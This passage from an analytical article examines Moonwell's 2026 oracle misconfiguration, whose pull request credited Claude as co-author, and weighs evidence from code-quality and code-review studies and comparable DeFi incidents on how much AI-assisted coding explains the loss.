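Token holders had to approve the use of the Apollo treasury, the commitment of future revenue and the authority to carry out the plan. It is unclear from the public record whether they approved all three. On 22 August, someone filed a counter-proposal for the Moonwell Foundation to pay from its own treasury instead of leaving users to rely on the remaining reserves. The Defiant reported on 27 August that repayment for cbETH depositors was "still unresolved". It does not report any payments to the February borrowers, including the first $310,000.

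A forum thread from 26 August concerned depositors who had not been liquidated but still could not withdraw their cbETH. Over-borrowers had taken about 470 cbETH from the pool. The remaining depositors' balances still included those tokens, so the first to withdraw could receive their full balances and leave nothing for the last.

On 27 August, an attacker inflated the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, and used it as collateral to borrow about $8.7 million of other assets. In response, Moonwell cut the borrow caps for all its main markets on Base to 1 wei, a token's smallest unit. This stopped new loans, the source of much of the income that the February plan relied on.

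The attack left many more people waiting for compensation. An AI-generated Basis Desk article, citing Moonwell's forum, reported that the market for cbBTC, Coinbase's bitcoin token, had about $4.29 million in bad debt and $12,612 in reserves in late October. Anthias estimated in September that cash and healthy loans covered only about 22 percent of what depositors were owed. Whenever a borrower repaid money, automated programs withdrew it before people could.

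Two governance proposals, MIP-X66 and MIP-X69, changed how interest builds up on the bad loans but included no compensation plan. On 3 November, a cbBTC depositor asked Moonwell for a repayment schedule and a system for dividing any recovered money in proportion to deposits. The depositor also asked whether the Foundation would contribute. If it agreed, the cbBTC depositors and the February borrowers could compete for the same treasury.

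### Changes to oracles, AI use and networks

Moonwell does not appear to have announced a price-range check or a faster way to correct an oracle after the February loss. In November 2025, Fechuky had written that Moonwell's contributors were evaluating price feeds that combine data from several kinds of exchange. These feeds would make it harder to distort a price by trading on one small exchange, but they would not have prevented the cbETH error, where the wrong setting bypassed a correct price.

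The August attack suggests that Moonwell still accepted very large price movements. On one exchange, MAMO's highest price within 24 hours was about 47 times its lowest. Moonwell's oracle may have reported a narrower range, but the price it reported still rose enough for the attacker to borrow millions of dollars against a token with a total market value of about $6 million.

The response was also slower than in February. Harrison reports that the security company Blockaid flagged the attack about an hour after it began, and that Moonwell announced the new caps roughly an hour later. The February error may have been easier to spot because it appeared as soon as a scheduled change took effect, when people were likely to be watching.

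Moonwell has given no public sign of changing how its developers use Claude or other AI tools. It continued to expand, and Miller reported a mid-2026 proposal to offer lending on Ethereum. By late August, everything outside Base, including any deposits on Ethereum, totaled only about $3.3 million.

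## How far the use of AI explains the loss

AI caused the loss only if, without an AI assistant, nobody would have chosen the wrong feed for cbETH, or someone would have caught the mistake before it went live. An assistant can make an error itself, and it can also make people less likely to notice one.

The public evidence does not show whether a person or Claude wrote the cbETH setting. If a person wrote it, the error would probably have happened without AI, which could have contributed only by making the pull request look more trustworthy than it was. If Claude wrote it, the developer might still have made the same mistake working alone. Blaming AI for the loss therefore requires evidence that Claude was more likely than a person to pick the wrong feed, or that its involvement made the reviewers less careful.

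### Three positions on the blame

Patrick Collins of Cyfrin stressed how convincing AI-written code can be. In a comment that Rekt quotes, he compared AI to "a really smart fast-working recently graduated post-grad" and warned that it would lose people millions of dollars.

The best case for this view is that an assistant lets one developer produce more code than colleagues can read closely, and that code with tidy comments and careful error handling doesn't look rushed. Pull request 578 partly fits this description. Claude's known edits were careful, and the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits in a week. Rekt adds that a developer looking at a price of $1.12 might have sensed that something was wrong, whereas an AI would not. But the settings file lists the names of price sources and contains no prices, so a developer working without AI would also have had to look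 up the price, and using Claude did not stop anyone from doing so.

Pashov later said that "even a senior Solidity developer" could have made the mistake, though he still blamed Moonwell for testing too little, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. The error supports his claim about senior developers, since it was one wrong name among similar names, in code that the compiler accepted. But his claim doesn't mean that a senior developer was as likely as Claude to make the mistake. If senior developers made it in one proposal out of a thousand and Claude made it in one out of a hundred, Pashov's statement would be true, but using senior developers instead of Claude would prevent nine out of ten such errors.

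Fraser Edwards of cheqd, a digital identity company, argued that developers should treat AI-written code as untrusted input. Untrusted input is data from outside a program, such as text typed into a web form, that the program must check before using. The rule is practical because developers can follow it without first settling how good AI is. At Moonwell, it would have called for extra checks on pull request 578, which visibly listed Claude as a co-author.

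The rule also depends on knowing which code an AI wrote, and the co-author line is an unreliable guide to that. If a team checks human-written settings and outside price feeds less strictly than AI-written code, it may miss errors in them. Moonwell had already lost more to false prices from such feeds than it lost in February.

### Moonwell's failures in October and November 2025

During the market crash of 10 October 2025, price feeds on Base valued the tokens AERO, VIRTUAL and MORPHO below their prices on exchanges. Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* describes how an attacker profited from the difference by using flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The attacker deposited the money from a flash loan at Moonwell as collateral, borrowed the undervalued tokens, sold them on an exchange and repaid the flash loan.

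Suppose a feed valued a token at $1.00 while an exchange paid $1.30. With $100,000 from a flash loan as collateral and a borrowing limit of 86 percent, the attacker could borrow 86,000 tokens and sell them for $111,800. Repaying the flash loan would leave a profit of $11,800. Moonwell would hold $100,000 of collateral against a debt worth $111,800 at the exchange price, so its shortfall would equal the attacker's profit. With an 86 percent limit, the method is profitable, before fees, whenever the exchange price is more than about 16 percent above the feed's price.

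The attacker repeated the process several times, borrowing between 85 and 88 percent of the collateral's value. This left about $1.7 million of bad debt, including roughly $1.3 million in VIRTUAL, according to Fechuky. The attack did not depend on a faulty change to Moonwell's code, and there is no sign that AI-written code contributed to it.

A false price in a single feed caused the failure of 4 November. According to Protos, a $129 million hack of Balancer, a crypto exchange, affected the market-based price feed for wrsETH. The feed then priced one wrsETH at about 1.65 million ETH. Behnke reports that the attacker deposited 0.02 wrsETH and drained 295 ETH, worth about $1 million, over several transactions. Behnke values the deposit at about $116,000, but at the false price it would have counted as roughly $116 million.

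Moonwell was left with about $3.7 million of bad debt, including some $3 million in cbXRP. Moonwell's own code did not produce the absurd November price, so AI-written code there could not have caused the error. Rekt's list of incidents also links that price to the Balancer hack, which conflicts with Rekt's remark about a missing multiplication.

These failures and February's $1.78 million loss left about $7.2 million of bad debt. Rekt's opening figure of $7.8 million exceeds the sum of the amounts it lists. The October and November failures account for three-quarters of the total, which is strong evidence that Moonwell handled wrong prices badly before Claude co-authored any part of pull request 578. They are weaker evidence for Pashov's claim about senior developers, because no developer chose the wrong feed in either case.

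### Aave's mispricing in March 2026

The error at Aave in March 2026 is a closer comparison because it involved a wrong setting. Like cbETH, the token wstETH slowly gains value against ether. Aave limits how fast its recorded exchange rate can rise, so that an attacker cannot inflate the value of the collateral. The limit works as follows:

maximum rate = reference rate + growth allowed since the reference date

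Chaos Labs, a risk management company that worked for Aave, ran an automated program that updated the reference rate and the reference date. According to *Post-Mortem*, a report on Aave's governance forum, the program needed to raise the reference rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the exchange rate from seven days earlier. This was an increase of 6.1 percent, but the contract allowed only 3 percent every three days, so the reference rate rose only to 1.1919. The program still set the reference date to seven days earlier, as if the whole increase had gone through.

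A week's growth from 1.1919 gave a maximum rate of 1.1939. The market rate was about 1.2285, according to Rekt's *Aave*, so the maximum lowered Aave's price by 2.85 percent. With the intended reference rate, the same week's growth would have given a maximum of about 1.230, slightly above the market rate. Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. The price was only slightly wrong and the collateral still covered the loans, so Aave had no bad debt.

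The accounts describe the program, "CAPO Risk Agent", as using calculations and fixed rules and don't mention a language model, though its name may suggest an AI agent. They don't attribute the error to AI-written code either. LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, points out in its *Post-Mortem* that outsiders could not inspect the program's code, so they also could not check who or what wrote it.

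LlamaRisk adds that this was the program's first update and that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* describes a testing system that had supported Aave for more than three years. But its usual tests did not cover a reference rate that had gone without an update for over a year. Rekt reports that a similar mismatch occurred about a month earlier, before the program had the connection it needed to make the change, and that nobody appeared to notice.

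The Aave case partly supports Pashov's position, because a specialist company got a price setting wrong and its tests missed it. But Aave's error required an unusual combination of an old rate and a limit on increases, and it moved the price by 2.85 percent. Moonwell's error was much easier to catch, because it was a single wrong name that cut the price by 99.95 percent.

| Incident | Cause of the wrong price | Result | Known role of AI-written code |
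|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell, October 2025 | Feeds fell below exchange prices in a crash | $1.7 million of bad debt | None |
| Moonwell, November 2025 | A feed reported an absurd value | $3.7 million of bad debt | None |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | A setting named the wrong feed | $1.78 million of bad debt | Claude co-authored the pull request; the author of the setting is unknown |
| Aave, March 2026 | A reference rate and its date did not match | About $26 million of liquidations, no bad debt | None |

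### Error rates in AI-written and human code

*Our new report* (2025), by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of an AI co-author, as Moonwell's did, with 150 that did not. The AI-assisted pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the others. Logic and correctness problems, which include misconfigurations, were 75 percent more common in the AI-assisted pull requests.

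Even if these figures applied to Moonwell, AI would still not be the more likely cause. If AI assistance makes an error 1.75 times as likely, about 100 of every 175 such errors in AI-assisted work would have happened anyway. The chance that the Moonwell error would not have happened without AI would then be 75 in 175, or 43 percent.

The true ratio for a case like Moonwell's could be higher or lower. CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, so the AI-assisted pull requests may have had more issues partly because they were longer. The company could not rule out undisclosed AI use in the others, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. CodeRabbit also benefits commercially when people worry about AI-written code.

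A good test can matter much more than whether AI helped write the code. Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers working alone pick a wrong price source in 1 percent of oracle proposals, and that AI assistance raises this to 1.75 percent. Giving up AI would then prevent 43 percent of the errors in AI-assisted proposals. A price comparison that catches 99 percent of wrong sources would stop those errors from going live, and developers could keep using AI.

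AI can also increase the number of errors by increasing the amount of code. CodeRabbit cites a report that pull requests per author rose by 20 percent in a year while incidents per pull request rose by 23.5 percent. Together, these figures mean about 48 percent more incidents per author, although they do not prove that AI caused the increase. This effect is hard to apply to a single proposal like Moonwell's. Moonwell had already started using the wrappers under an earlier proposal, so it would probably have extended them to cbETH at some point without AI.

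Larger academic comparisons cover other programming languages. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code from people and three AI models and found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in the AI-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which covers Python, Java and C, warns that overall comparisons between people and AI hide important differences between languages and models. It also advises reviewers to look for more than excessive complexity, because AI-written code is often compact and regular. Moonwell's error was also in a simple list.

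### Tests of AI-built applications and smart contracts

ForkLog's article about the Moonwell loss cited a study that found 69 vulnerabilities in 15 applications built with AI. In the study, the security company Tenzai had five coding agents, including Claude Code, each build the same three web applications from identical instructions. According to the researchers' summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026), the instructions described what each application should do but gave no guidance on security. The researchers looked for flaws with automated tools and AI agents, and people verified every finding. Their summary lists 70 vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* lists 69.

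That is about 4.6 vulnerabilities per application. Tenzai did not ask human developers to build the same applications, so the study cannot show whether AI did worse than people. None of the applications had exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaws, which are two of the best-known web vulnerabilities.

The kinds of errors are more relevant to Moonwell than the total. Three of the five agents let users create products with negative prices when the instructions did not rule it out. The agents also left out nearly all standard security controls that nobody had requested. At Moonwell, Claude added a check against negative prices, but the pull request had no check for positive but absurd prices. If Claude adds little beyond what people request, that would explain why it did not add one. The same explanation may apply to Moonwell's human developers, who did not add one either.

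*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested 12 coding agents on 186 real programming tasks where human developers had once made security errors. With one agent, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57 percent of the solutions worked but only 11.8 percent were secure. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the instructions did not solve the problem. Because people had already got all of these tasks wrong, the results show that AI often fails in the same places as people, but not which of them fails more often overall.

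For *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026), Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan used three AI models to generate 1,033 Solidity contracts from 34 descriptions, worded as a junior developer might write them. They then checked the contracts with Slither, a program that searches code for known patterns of weakness. Slither flagged at least one vulnerability in 47.4 percent of the contracts from GPT-4.1, 53.2 percent from Gemini 2.5 and more than 75 percent from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

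Claude looks worst by these percentages, but its contracts were also much longer, averaging 222 lines against 33 for GPT-4.1. The study's totals work out to about 8 vulnerabilities found by Slither per 1,000 lines from Claude, 14 from Gemini and 20 from GPT-4.1. Claude also had the fewest high-severity vulnerabilities, with 16 against 24 for GPT-4.1 and 41 for Gemini. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, and longer contracts may do more.

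Do and colleagues conclude that developers should treat such contracts as untrusted code, which is close to Edwards's position. But the study does not compare them with human-written contracts, and most of the flaws it counts have low severity. Slither also cannot detect flaws that depend on market conditions. It probably would not have flagged Moonwell's cbETH setting, because the setting named a real feed with the correct interface.

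None of these studies compares the error rates of AI-written and human-written smart contracts, so they cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely than a Solidity developer to choose the wrong feed.

### Whether AI makes reviewers less careful

Collins's argument depends mainly on how people react to AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Among pull requests that received a review, 8 percent of the AI-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 25 percent of the human-written ones.

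People reviewed AI-written code more often than this suggests, because many pull requests had both human and AI reviewers. Counting those, and including pull requests that nobody reviewed in the totals, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of AI-written pull requests and 31 percent of human-written ones. When they took part, they left fewer comments on the AI-written ones, about 1.4 per pull request against 2.4, not counting commands to AI agents or other automated tools. These counts include short replies such as "thanks", so they are only a rough measure of attention.

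Moonwell's pull request 578 had both Copilot and human reviewers, which was a common combination. But the study covers pull requests that AI agents submitted, and a person submitted this one.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when they are told an AI wrote it. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI assistants became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants.

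Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The largest increase was 60 percent, or about 15 seconds, for a complex passage of 25 lines. Some participants said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of the jumps their eyes made across the code suggested that they did not read it more closely.

The experiment does not refute Collins, because he was talking about how persuasive AI-written code is, and none of the code in the experiment came from an AI. The researchers inserted errors but did not measure how many the participants found. It is also unclear whether Moonwell's reviewers noticed the co-author line, which was in a commit message and not beside the faulty setting.

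Two other studies indirectly support Collins. One of them, *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), found that AI-written pull requests contained nearly twice as much redundancy as human ones, yet reviewers' comments on them were more neutral or positive. It suggests that plausible code may make reviewers less vigilant, but a comment's tone is weak evidence of how carefully the reviewer read the code.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that logical defects made up 9 percent of the defects that human reviewers reported in AI-written code, compared with 16 percent in human-written code. Either the AI-written code had relatively fewer logical defects or the reviewers missed more of them. The second possibility would matter for Moonwell, where the error was a logical defect.

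Developers often complain about the review workload. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects comments that AI produces code much faster while the number of reviewers stays the same. Some developers also find polished AI-written code harder to review because there may be no author who can explain the reasoning behind it. At Moonwell, the reviewers could have asked the contributor why the cbETH entry named that feed.

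Heavy use of AI agents may affect review more than occasional AI help does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source projects related to AI and found similar review rates for AI-assisted and other pull requests after adjusting for differences between contributors. But fewer than 30 percent of pull requests from "fleet operators" of AI agents received a human review. Human comments per 1,000 lines also fell over time. If the Moonwell contributor's thousand commits in a week came from AI agents, fleet operators may be a better comparison than ordinary users of an assistant. Pull request 578 did get a human review, though, so the question is how closely the reviewers read it.

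### Whether this was the first loss from vibe-coded Solidity

Pashov asked whether the Moonwell loss was the first hack of vibe-coded Solidity code, and Protos wrote that such a loss had been "only a matter of time". Proving that it was the first would require evidence that Claude wrote the faulty setting, that the developers accepted it with little or no review, and that no earlier loss had the same cause. The public evidence, including the co-author line, does not establish any of these. The code passed a human review, so it was not vibe-coded in the strict sense unless that review was a formality.

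Developers used AI to write Solidity before February 2026 and could do so without leaving any trace, so an earlier loss from AI-written code might look like a loss from any other bug. It is therefore safer to call Moonwell the first widely publicised loss in which the faulty Solidity change openly credited an AI model.

No later loss in 2026 appears to have clearer evidence than Moonwell's that AI-written Solidity was the cause. Rekt's article on Aave groups that case with Moonwell and YieldBlox, a lending pool that lost $10 million in February after attackers manipulated a price in a market with almost no trading. The article does not attribute the Aave or YieldBlox case to AI-written code. Its summary of Moonwell describes the loss as a "configuration-level oracle error" and does not mention Claude.

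More losses will probably involve code with an AI co-author, even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI use in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of its study, and describes this as a minimum. If an AI helps with half of a project's changes, it will have helped with about half of the faulty ones by chance alone. Likewise, if the Moonwell contributor used Claude for nearly everything, almost any mistake they made would have been in code that listed Claude as a co-author.

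### What each party controlled

The contributor decided how to use Claude, what to ask it and which code to submit. They could have checked the price from the new cbETH wrapper whether or not they had written the setting themselves. They were therefore best placed to catch the error, but a protocol holding about $90 million should not have depended on one person's care. Similarly, if AI is like a recent graduate, as Collins suggests, an employer who uses the graduate's work without checking it is responsible for the result.

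The reviewers could have refused to merge the code until someone supplied a list of prices before and after the change. They bear more responsibility if Moonwell asked them to check the settings than if it asked them to review only the programming. Moonwell's core developers controlled the testing process and could also have added a price check after the November failure.

WELL holders could have rejected MIP-X43, but the mistake was hard to see in the proposal. They had more control over the rules for proposals. After two price failures in the autumn, they could have required every oracle change to include a price comparison, which even voters who do not write software could have read.

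Anthropic controlled how it trained Claude and how its coding tools behaved by default. It could try to make Claude more likely to question a price source or suggest a missing test unprompted, which Tenzai found coding agents do poorly. GitHub had similar control over Copilot. Neither company decided which tests Moonwell ran or when the code went live. Anthropic would bear more responsibility if Claude had chosen the feed and assured the developer that it was correct than if the developer had told Claude which feed to use.

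At Aave, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility "regardless of where the root cause sits" because it operated the program that sent the faulty update. Aave planned to repay users with recovered funds and money from its treasury. One delegate, who votes on behalf of token holders, supported the repayment but demanded that the responsible company reimburse the treasury. Moonwell's repayment plan also draws on shared funds, but Moonwell has not publicly said which person or team was responsible for checking the price of cbETH.
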